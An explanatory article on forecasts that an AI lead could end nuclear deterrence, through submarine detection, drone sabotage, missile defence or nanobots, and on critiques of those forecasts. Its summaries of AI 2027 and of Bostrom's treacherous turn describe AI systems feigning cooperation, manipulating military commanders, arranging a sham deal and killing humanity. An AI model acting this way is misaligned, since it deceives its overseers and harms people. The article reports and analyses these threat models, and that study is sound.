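# Scenarios of AI-enabled military dominance: nanobots, perfect missile defence and the end of nuclear deterrence

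## Nuclear deterrence and what it would take to overturn it

Scenarios of AI-enabled military dominance are forecasts in which one state gains such a large lead in artificial intelligence that it can disarm its nuclear-armed rivals or safely ignore their weapons. Depending on the author, the state uses swarms of tiny machines, sensors that find every submarine, or defences that stop every missile. All of these scenarios lead to the end of nuclear deterrence, the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation.

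Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, discussed nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. They argue that as long as deterrence holds, a lead in AI may bring great economic and military advantages but will not necessarily let one major power dominate another. If AI undermines deterrence, they say, the leading state could threaten and coerce its adversaries almost without limit.

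### Why the ability to strike back deters

A government considering a nuclear attack has to account for retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker, which makes a first strike against it suicidal.

The size of an arsenal is therefore a poor guide to how well it deters. A few dozen warheads that nobody can find deter better than a thousand that an enemy could destroy in one morning, and in a crisis the exposed warheads may even tempt the enemy to attack. Britain relies on submarines that survive by staying hidden. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, count four of them, armed with long-range nuclear ballistic missiles. One is always at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard.

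Preventing retaliation is also harder than retaliating. A state that hopes to escape retaliation by striking first has to launch a counterforce attack, meaning one aimed at the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Those weapons are small and either armoured or hidden, while the retaliating state can aim at cities, which are large and don't move. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate is called a "splendid first strike".

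When both rivals have a second-strike capability, neither can win a nuclear war, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. They still compete, however. Winter-Levy, following the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, says that resolve then matters more than strength, so the advantage goes to the side that cares more about the issue and will run a higher risk of nuclear escalation. By his estimate, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet there are limits to what Washington can make Moscow do on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

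Nuclear deterrence does not prevent every conventional attack on a nuclear-armed state. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, and Kristensen and Korda report that some of those bases probably have nuclear missions. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, and deterrence plausibly helped to limit what followed the strikes.

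### How the forces survive

Nuclear states usually spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher, so that an enemy would have to solve several different problems at once.

A silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds one missile. Satellites can photograph silos, so they can't rely on concealment. Their armour and numbers protect them, because an attacker needs at least one accurate, powerful weapon for each silo. How many warheads each weapon can destroy depends on what the silo contains. The United States has put a single warhead on each of its 400 silo-based missiles, so an enemy would need at least 400 warheads to destroy 400. Russia's 40 Voevoda missiles can carry up to ten warheads each, so an attacker might destroy 400 warheads with 40. Kristensen and Korda point out that missiles with several independently aimed warheads also let an attacker use fewer missiles against silos,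 because each can hit up to ten. They add that this puts leaders under pressure to fire first in a crisis. It is also the main argument for launch on warning (firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands).

Submarines survive by being hard to find. Winter-Levy puts the search area at tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers mostly have to listen, and engineers design submarines' propellers, hull coatings and machinery to keep noise to a minimum. Winter-Levy says nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another under water.

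On land, Russia and China hide some of their long-range missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks that carry and fire them. These trucks are much easier to destroy than silos, so they depend on the enemy not knowing where they are. Crews hide them under netting, beneath bridges or in tunnels, and move them often. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy attributes to politics, saying Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

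Bombers are the most exposed of the four while on a runway. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's roughly 67 strategic bombers in 2025, and about 60 remain by Kristensen and Korda's count. Air forces can protect bombers by dispersing them to more airfields or having them take off on warning. Leaders can recall a bomber after takeoff, unlike a ballistic missile after launch. Russia moved significant numbers of its bombers to three other bases in 2025, and the United States plans to expand from three bomber bases to five.

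### What the United States, Russia and China rely on

The world's nine nuclear-armed states hold about 12,200 warheads, down from a peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). About 9,745 of today's warheads are in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The United States, Russia and China own almost nine tenths of the usable warheads. The other six states (France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) have about 1,025 between them.

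The newest figures for the three largest arsenals come from the yearbook chapter and two reviews by the Federation of American Scientists, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (both Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese launcher counts come from *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the table that accompanies the second review.

| | United States | Russia | China |
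|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for intercontinental land-based missiles | 400, all silos | 324, silos and trucks | 475, silos and trucks |
| Ballistic-missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Nuclear-capable long-range bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

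The three states rely on different forces. More than half of America's deployed warheads, about 970, are on submarines. Russia has about 892 deployed warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. China's land-based missiles account for 509 of its 620 warheads. About 100 of those 509 are for the DF-26, whose 4,000-kilometre range is too short to reach the continental United States. Of China's 475 intercontinental launchers, 343 are silos and 132 are trucks. An attacker trying to disarm the United States would above all have to find submarines, while the main targets in China would be on land.

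Kristensen and colleagues think that China, unlike the other two, stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers, and that Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers makes him unlikely to hand them over to the military in normal times. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore have to reach the storage sites, and most of the launchers might be unarmed. Once crews had fitted the warheads in a crisis, the attacker would have to hit different, more scattered targets.

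If an attacker misses even one submarine, the number of warheads it carries matters a great deal. Winter-Levy puts the maximum at 200, but usual loads are well below that. An American submarine has 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 in total. A similar calculation gives about 64 for a Russian submarine in service. A Chinese submarine has 12 missiles with one warhead each.

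These numbers warrant some caution. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both the yearbook and the federation's reviews, so agreement between the two confirms little. The estimates also depend partly on the American government's. The Russian total rose this year largely because the researchers revised it after US Strategic Command published its own figure of about 4,600 in March 2026. They can match the Pentagon's estimate for China, in the low 600s, only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos.

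The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent from its reserves. Loading the extra warheads could take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles. For now, the Russian government says it will keep to the old limits.

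### Three routes to overturning deterrence

Retaliation requires a chain of events. Some weapons have to survive the attack, their crews have to receive an order to fire, and the warheads have to reach their targets. Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways of undermining a second-strike capability, and each breaks the chain at a different link:

- A state could destroy the rival's entire arsenal in a splendid first strike. It would have to locate every weapon beforehand, including the submarines at sea and the mobile launchers.
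- It could prevent the order to retaliate from being given or received, by disabling the rival's nuclear command network: the sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a response.
- It could build missile defences good enough that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to get through.

A simple product shows how the routes combine. Let N be the number of warheads ready for use, s the share that survives the first strike, c the share whose crews receive a valid order, and l the leakage, meaning the share of attacking warheads that gets past the defences. The number that arrives is then

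N × s × c × l

If any one factor falls to zero, retaliation fails, so in principle a state needs to complete only one of the routes. The effects of partial success on different routes multiply. Suppose an attacker destroyed 95 percent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, left the command network intact, and intercepted 90 percent of what Russia then launched. About 90 warheads would survive the attack, and nine would get through.

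Nine nuclear explosions on cities would be an unprecedented catastrophe, and most governments would presumably consider it unacceptable. Some strategists see value in destroying most of a rival's arsenal even if part of it survives, a policy called damage limitation. This would reduce retaliation but not overturn deterrence, which requires bringing the number of retaliatory explosions so close to zero, with such confidence, that the attacker's leaders no longer fear retaliation.

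That requirement is hard to meet when there are many targets. Suppose all of China's 132 truck-mounted intercontinental launchers carry armed missiles, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 132 is 0.99 to the power of 132, or about 27 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.96 percent against each launcher.

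The calculation assumes that each mobile launcher's survival is independent of the others', which would not hold in a real attack. A sensor good enough to find one launcher might find nearly all of them, sharply improving the attacker's odds, but a decoy that fools the sensor once might fool it everywhere. Much of the disagreement about AI and deterrence is over which of these is more likely, and whether a government could know the answer before it attacked.

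### Dominance with and without a nuclear balance

In these scenarios, the breakthrough generally comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, or from superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them.

This outcome is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines it as a level of technological and other advantages that would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. A state that could disarm China but still had to fear Russia would not meet this definition. A state that could dominate the world would meet it, whether or not it chose to do so.

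Many advantages short of that would still transform world politics. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two tiers of advantage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper uses "superweapon" for an AI-derived breakthrough that could alter the strategic balance and surprise rivals.

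In the lower tier, "subnuclear dominance", a state can project power widely and subdue adversaries, but its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and next-generation drones. The upper tier, a "strategic monopoly" on power, removes the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to the winner's will. In a world with nine nuclear-armed states, a strategic monopoly is close to what Bostrom's term requires.

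Most of the weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues list as threats to mutual assured destruction fit the three routes. A "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, and a system that pinpoints every mobile launcher would both help a state carry out a splendid first strike. An anti-missile system that eliminates an adversary's ability to strike back is the third route. They also describe a "fog of war machine", which generates elaborate deceptions so that leaders misread what is happening. This is closest to an attack on the command network. Their last category, "unknown unknowns", covers weapons that nobody can yet foresee, so it doesn't fit any of the routes and is hard to argue for or against.

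The border between the tiers depends partly on what would lead the victim to use nuclear weapons. Under Russia's 2024 deterrence policy, as Kristensen and colleagues summarise it, the conditions for nuclear use include an action against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces, and conventional aggression that critically threatens the country's sovereignty. A cyberweapon that wrecked Russia's power grid and communications could meet both conditions without damaging any warheads. If Moscow would act on this policy, the weapon's owner could not use it fully without risking nuclear retaliation, which subnuclear dominance does not prevent.

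## How the scenarios are put together

Writers who expect AI to overturn nuclear deterrence seldom describe a weapon in engineering detail. They describe a sequence of events, which is much the same from one author to the next:

1. One state gains a lead in AI.
2. Its AI systems compress decades of military research into a few years.
3. The research yields new weapons, and factories build enough of them to matter.
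4. The leader disarms its rival, by destroying the rival's nuclear forces, cutting them off from their commanders or intercepting what they launch.
5. The rival submits.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic by judging each step under today's conditions. In a world where AI had already done a century of research in ten years, new weapons would be far more likely than they look now.

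### Aschenbrenner's paragraph on nuclear deterrents

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains an influential version of the sequence. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would fit a century of military advances into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would then mean "complete dominance", and even a few months might be enough. In one paragraph he argues that the leader could probably also destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively.

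Aschenbrenner begins with detection. He writes that better sensor networks and analysis could locate "even the quietest current nuclear submarines", and adds in brackets that the same goes for mobile launchers. This supports the disarmament step, because an attacker has to find weapons before destroying them. But the attacker would also need something within reach of every submarine and launcher at the same moment, which Aschenbrenner takes for granted. He also compares future sensors with today's submarines, as if the rival would build no quieter ones while the sensors were in development. And he groups together two separate problems, since listening for a submarine has little in common with spotting a mobile launcher from orbit.

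Aschenbrenner's next example is millions or billions of mouse-sized autonomous drones, which would slip behind enemy lines to locate, sabotage and "decapitate" the nuclear forces. They would serve two of the routes to disarmament, destroying weapons and disrupting command. Aschenbrenner assumes the weapons step. He mentions advances in stealth, but not how the drones would get their power, find their way or reach a submarine at sea. The drones would also have to stay secret despite their numbers. If the defenders found only one in a million, a force of a billion would give them a thousand to study.

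On missile defence he cites a real case, Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles (his count), of which the defenders reportedly intercepted "99%". By that figure, three got through. That is a success against conventional warheads, but three nuclear warheads could have destroyed three cities. At the same interception rate, about 18 of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would get through.

Aschenbrenner's remedy is to build far more interceptors than the opponent has missiles. In an "industrial explosion", robots would build factories that build more robots, and those factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Russia's land launchers and submarines can carry about 530 long-range missiles, so even 2,000 interceptors for each missile would mean more than a million interceptors. As Aschenbrenner acknowledges, this argument supports the disarmament step only if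 the industrial explosion happens. He also assumes that the number of opposing missiles stays fixed while the leader's factories multiply.

Finally, he says he has not even considered completely new scientific paradigms, and gives the example of "remotely deactivating all the nukes". He proposes no mechanism, and the phrase only restates the disarmament step, so it isn't evidence that the step is possible. But he can reasonably expect superintelligent researchers to find things nobody can now foresee. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a precedent from 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next day. Building the bomb still took another twelve years and an enormous industrial project.

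None of these clauses deals with submission. Aschenbrenner infers dominance over a rival from the ability to disarm it, without considering whether the leader would strike, threaten to strike or wait.

### How other authors fill in the steps

Hendrycks and colleagues list many of the same superweapons as Aschenbrenner, but they expect rivals to see the breakthrough coming and perhaps attack while they still can, which could end the sequence during its first step. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

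*AI 2027* (2025), by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor. In August 2027 American officials begin to worry that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. The story then splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain keeps racing, both governments set up special economic zones in 2028. AI systems direct the building of factories there, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. By 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new interceptors, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues add a few thousand undersea drones that would tail nuclear submarines and attack them all at the same time.

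Neither ending contains a disarming strike. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, the President at first chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose", despite his AI's warning that China might go to war to prevent it. Both endings lead to a deal between the United States and China. In the racing ending, the deal is a sham that the AI systems arranged for their own purposes, and they later kill almost everyone with biological weapons. The AIs in that ending also use fear of a first strike to manipulate people. OpenBrain's AI convinces American commanders that China is working on an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and they respond by handing more of the military over to the AI. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing.

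*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ben Zweibelson's article in a Marine Corps University Press journal, opens with a short fiction in which the rival also reacts. OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse engineering. By 2030 the American system has produced nearly a century of scientific progress, including defences that render any incoming weapon "inert". In May it takes control of all American defence systems. Within 12 hours the Chinese system judges the threat almost certain and responds worldwide. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, and humanity falls back to the seventeenth century. The American side has both the research leap and the perfect shield, but the rival still doesn't submit. Zweibelson agrees with Aschenbrenner about the pace of research, but he draws on Aschenbrenner's essay, so this isn't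 independent support.

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, takes a different approach and sets out his assumptions before discussing any weapon:

- The date is between 2032 and 2038, and AI has kept improving at roughly its recent pace.
- AI can do most programming and almost all low-expertise office work, and it speeds up engineering. It is "not necessarily superintelligent", and people still do the parts of a project it handles badly.
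- Either the United States or China is significantly ahead. Russia has no significant AI industry, so it appears only as a target.
- The attack comes without warning in peacetime. Silos, ports, airfields and the garrisons of mobile launchers are then at known locations, and only a handful of submarines at sea are missing.
- The leader needs two to five years to build its forces after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

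Pimpale asks whether such an attack is technically feasible and leaves aside whether a government would order it. He says little about the six smaller nuclear states, though he notes that NATO's treaty would commit Britain and France if China attacked the United States.

The assumptions are explicit, and some are hard to reconcile. A surprise attack requires secrecy, but Pimpale's attacker also needs thousands of new interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. He suggests that a state could disguise orbital weapons as something like a space data centre, but admits that a spy could expose the scheme. If the leading state builds openly, its rival might "capitulate without a fight". But the rival would have years to work on countermeasures, and it could move its launchers out of their garrisons, removing the easy targets that make a peacetime attack attractive.

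### Three classes of imagined weapon

The weapons in these texts differ greatly in how much anyone knows about them. Some are existing systems made better, cheaper or more numerous. Others are devices that known physics may allow but nobody has built. A few are placeholders, described only by the effect they would have, with the way to achieve it still to be invented.

| Class | Weapon | Who describes it |
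|---|---|---|
| Extension of existing systems | Improved sensors and analysis that locate submarines and mobile launchers | Aschenbrenner, Pimpale, Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Extension of existing systems | Undersea drones that tail submarines | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Extension of existing systems | More accurate missiles with much smaller warheads | Pimpale |
| Extension of existing systems | Cheap interceptors in very large numbers | Aschenbrenner, Pimpale |
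| Extension of existing systems | A cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Allowed by known physics, perhaps, but unbuilt | Mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces | Aschenbrenner |
| Allowed by known physics, perhaps, but unbuilt | Insect-sized drones that poison soldiers | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Allowed by known physics, perhaps, but unbuilt | A missile defence that leaves the enemy no way to strike back | Hendrycks and colleagues |
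| Placeholder | Remote deactivation of all nuclear weapons | Aschenbrenner |
| Placeholder | Defences that render any incoming weapon inert | Zweibelson |
| Placeholder | "Unknown unknowns" | Hendrycks and colleagues |

Some entries could be classified differently. A "transparent ocean" would be an extension if it meant many more underwater microphones and drones, but not if it meant a new way of seeing through seawater. An orbital force of 100,000 interceptors is so far beyond anything in service that it barely counts as an extension, although Pimpale argues that the technologies are known and the obstacles are cost and speed.

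The classes call for different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test claims about the extensions against costs and performance records, and can calculate limits for many of the unbuilt devices. They can't do either for a placeholder, so how likely it seems depends almost entirely on how much one expects from AI research in general. Aschenbrenner moves from better sensors to remote deactivation within a single paragraph, and a reader who accepts the sensors may become just as confident about inventions that have none of the same support.

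### The Gulf War and the conquistadors

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth, sensors and tank sights, none of which was "godlike". If AI made research ten times faster, a lead of two or three calendar years would create an equal gap.

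The Gulf War is good evidence that a moderate lead can be enough to rout a conventional army, though the "100-hour ground war" he describes followed more than five weeks of bombing. The coalition had also built its weapons and trained with them before the war began, whereas a state two years ahead in research would still have to turn its designs into forces ready to fight.

The comparison fails at the disarmament step, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could easily absorb the loss of 31 tanks, but the war would have been unthinkable if that many Iraqi nuclear warheads could have survived. The closest thing to a search for a nuclear arsenal was the coalition's hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm afterwards that aircraft had destroyed any. Iraq's government also did not submit in the sense the scenarios require,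 since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Hendrycks and colleagues use an older example, suggesting that a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, but these alone did not decide the conquest. As Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in a note to their scenario, Hernán Cortés had to escape from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and destroyed it only after allying with Tlaxcala and other rival city-states, whose soldiers made up most of his army. Smallpox also killed a large part of the population. The Aztecs had no way to harm Spain, so they had nothing like a second-strike capability. The conquest is better evidence for a different danger, that a state with an AI lead could win over its rival's enemies and discontented allies and have them do much of the fighting.

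Zweibelson instead invents an example in which 1930s Germany has stealth bombers and turbine-powered tanks. This conveys what a century's lead would mean for a conventional war. But he gives the Germans finished weapons and their neighbours nothing, so his example starts after the steps in dispute.

### Extrapolation and the passive opponent

Aschenbrenner also extrapolates from the twentieth century as a whole. He asks readers to imagine its military progress compressed into less than ten years. Militaries would go from horses and trenches to tank armies in the first couple of years, then to nuclear weapons, and then to stealth and precision strikes.

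For this to happen, AI would have to speed up nearly everything that military research involves. Pimpale, who shares much of Aschenbrenner's optimism, notes that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a task. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

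1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, a project would finish ten times faster only if that share takes up 90 percent of the time now. All the flight tests, sea trials and construction that AI could not speed up would have to fit in the remaining 10 percent.

Faster research would also have to favour the attacker. Over the second half of the twentieth century, sonar improved and submarines became quieter, and deterrence survived. The best answer on the attacker's side comes from the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which argues that deterrence survived because each advance was small and slow enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

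That argument works only if the rival can't accelerate too. Elsewhere in his essay, Aschenbrenner argues that it can. He expects an all-out Chinese effort, believes China could outbuild the United States in data centres and steal its algorithms, and foresees new weapons and defences that "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria". For that to happen repeatedly, a new balance must form between disruptions. But in his paragraph on nuclear deterrents, he doesn't account for any new Chinese submarines, decoys or missiles.

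In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) makes a similar complaint about that scenario's final attack with biological weapons. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that if medicine had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029, people in mid-2030 would plausibly have wearable devices that could make and inject treatments against any infection as it happened. His point applies to weapons generally, because an author who grants the attacker decades of progress has to explain why the victims have made none.

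A rival that can't keep up might still act early. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, suggests that a China three months behind might consider strikes on American data centres, and that this danger could make a deal possible. Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise conclude that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". When these writers include the rival's moves, a clean disarmament is one of several possible outcomes, and neither they nor Zweibelson choose it for their stories. Pimpale allows the defender countermeasures, but assumes that the attacker's better AI would find answers to them faster.

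### Whether any single weapon has to work

The authors argue that no single weapon on these lists has to work, even if critics can find fault with each one. Aschenbrenner offers his weapons as examples of what a billion superintelligent scientists might produce, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call their list "very incomplete".

Probability theory gives the reply some support. Suppose there are ten candidate weapons, each with a 10 percent chance of overturning deterrence. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But all ten would depend on fast testing and manufacture, and on a rival that failed to respond. If one such condition determined whether each weapon succeeded, they would all succeed or fail together, and the probability would stay near 10 percent.

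Many of the listed weapons would also be needed together. An attacker planning a splendid first strike against Russia would need both the submarine sensors and the launcher trackers, and the attack could fail if either did.

A stronger version of the reply is that several imperfect weapons could do the job together. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is sceptical of both a perfect first strike and a perfect shield, but points out that defences need only "mop up" the missiles that survive an initial attack. Pimpale relies on the same combination. For an average of one of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads to arrive, a single measure would have to stop 99.94 percent of them. A first strike, an attack on the command network and a missile defence could together achieve the same result if each stopped about 92 percent of the warheads that remained. There would still be roughly a 63 percent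 chance that at least one warhead arrives. To bring that down to 5 percent, each measure would have to stop about 97 percent.

These figures assume that the measures fail independently, but launch on warning could make them fail together. If Russian commanders fired in time, the first strike would hit empty silos, the attack on the command network would come too late, and the defence would face a much larger salvo. The essay also questions whether the combination would work against every opponent. Even if the United States reached AGI first, it would probably fail to undermine China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to reinforce it. Russia, with almost no AI industry, might keep its warheads and still decline until it became vulnerable to political collapse.

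## Nanobots and insect-sized weapons

The smallest weapons in these scenarios are nanobots, machines built molecule by molecule and too small to see. They have little in common with the insect-sized and mouse-sized drones that writers often list alongside them. A mouse-sized drone is a small version of an ordinary aircraft, and several armies already fly similar drones. A nanobot that threatened a nuclear arsenal would have to copy itself and then carry out sabotage. Nobody has built such a nanobot, and scientists disagree about whether anybody can.

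### From *Engines of Creation* to superintelligence

The idea of nanobots comes from the American engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* was published in 1986 and republished in 2006 as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006). Drexler describes "assemblers", devices that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, atom by atom from common raw materials. He also warns that runaway replicators could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a danger that became known as grey goo.

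Military interest followed in the 1990s. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a nanotechnology conference in 1995 that the technology had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) examined how it might affect a confrontation between states. Writers at American military colleges began writing about the subject in the early 2000s, and some quoted Gubrud's warning that deterrence would become obsolete. These writers expected tiny robots that could inspect, mend or destroy chosen materials, though most research at the time was on materials, electronics and optics.

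In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the attacker is the AI itself rather than a state. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* divides his takeover scenario into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It then takes over its own improvement and becomes far better than humanity at skills such as hacking, strategy and technological research. Next, it prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps by killing the people who might oppose it. Bostrom calls the point when it stops cooperating "the treacherous turn". For the last phase, he imagines that tiny factories have already been scattered unnoticed around the world and all begin producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at a set time.

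The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Davis pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth gave no animal control of the planet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they say their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology, and they think its first owner would gain a permanent decisive strategic advantage. They left nanotechnology out of the book's takeover story because they believe an AI could win without it.

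An AI with no country to protect has an easier task than a government. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrations, replicators poison almost everyone on Earth, and the exception they mention is anyone who has spent the past month in a submarine. Those survivors would hardly matter to an AI that wanted to be rid of humanity. But a state trying to escape nuclear retaliation would need above all to stop the crews of missile submarines, and it would also have to protect its own population from the weapon.

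### Why fast replication rewards the first to arm

Gubrud starts from a difference between nuclear weapons and weapons made by self-replicating factories. Once two states have a second-strike capability, a few hundred extra warheads on one side change little, so the other has no need to match them week by week. Replicating factories would grow exponentially, and a short delay could be ruinous. If both sides' factories double in every period τ, and one side starts a time d after the other, the leader's numerical advantage while both are growing is

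2^(d/τ)

Gubrud suggests that a mature replicator might copy itself in 15 minutes. At that rate, a rival that responded two hours late would be eight generations behind and outnumbered 256 to one. He thinks a ratio of only a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike.

The advantage would also be brief. Gubrud expects growth to slow, perhaps within hours, as each side runs out of accessible matter and energy, and a laggard with similar resources would then catch up. Both sides would therefore know that the leader had good reason to attack before that happened.

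He doesn't think equality would make the two sides safe. Their machines would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, where no state can exclude another. One side could order its machines to attack everywhere at once, and the other side's warnings could travel no faster than light. The advantage of firing first would grow as the machines multiplied and the distances between them shrank. Missile submarines would also be unable to hide in a sea full of tiny sensors.

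In another of Gubrud's examples, which is closer to today's scenarios, devices as small as tiny insects could secretly enter a rival's territory in peacetime and disable its weapons at a set time. Governments have traditionally tolerated spying, so a state that found such devices might not know whether it was being spied on or was about to be disarmed.

Even so, Gubrud thought it implausible that any state would gain a large enough lead to disarm its rivals. An early lead would be very expensive, and several other industrial states would be only a few years behind. A threatened nuclear power could use that time to hide its weapons better or build more of them, and he estimated that even China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads within a decade or so. Early nanomachines would probably also be sensitive to radiation. He was more worried that fear of a rival's breakthrough would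 start an arms race among roughly equal powers.

Gubrud's argument depends heavily on the doubling time. He extends the argument to ordinary factories run entirely by AI, but acknowledges that they would probably replicate much more slowly. If such factories doubled once a year, a rival that started three months late would be outnumbered by only about 1.2 to one and would have months to respond.

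### What molecular manufacturing would require

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random and react when conditions are right. Molecular manufacturing would instead use arrays of nanoscale devices to guide reactive molecules into place, as Drexler explained in a conversation with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2015). The feedstock would be cheap molecules containing elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

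The basic operation is called mechanosynthesis. A tool picks up a few atoms, carries them to an exact spot, lets them bond there and releases them. To build anything useful, it has to repeat this millions of times while coping with vibration, errors, damage and heat. Drexler's 1992 textbook, *Nanosystems*, gives each of these problems its own chapter, and *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, an online study of the book, covers the same problems. A self-copying machine must also be able to make all its own parts, including the tool.

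Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. Drexler cites the article's subtitle, which gives this answer to the question of how soon such machines will appear: "The simple answer is never." The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley as writing that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". He argued that the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit around the reaction, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

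*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces their exchange of letters. Drexler answered that his devices would not need fingers to handle individual atoms. They would bring whole reactive molecules together, and he argued that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines) prove molecular machinery can do this. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes and would position molecules mechanically. Smalley's last objection was that pushing two molecules together isn't enough to make them react as intended, because the surrounding atoms also affect the outcome.

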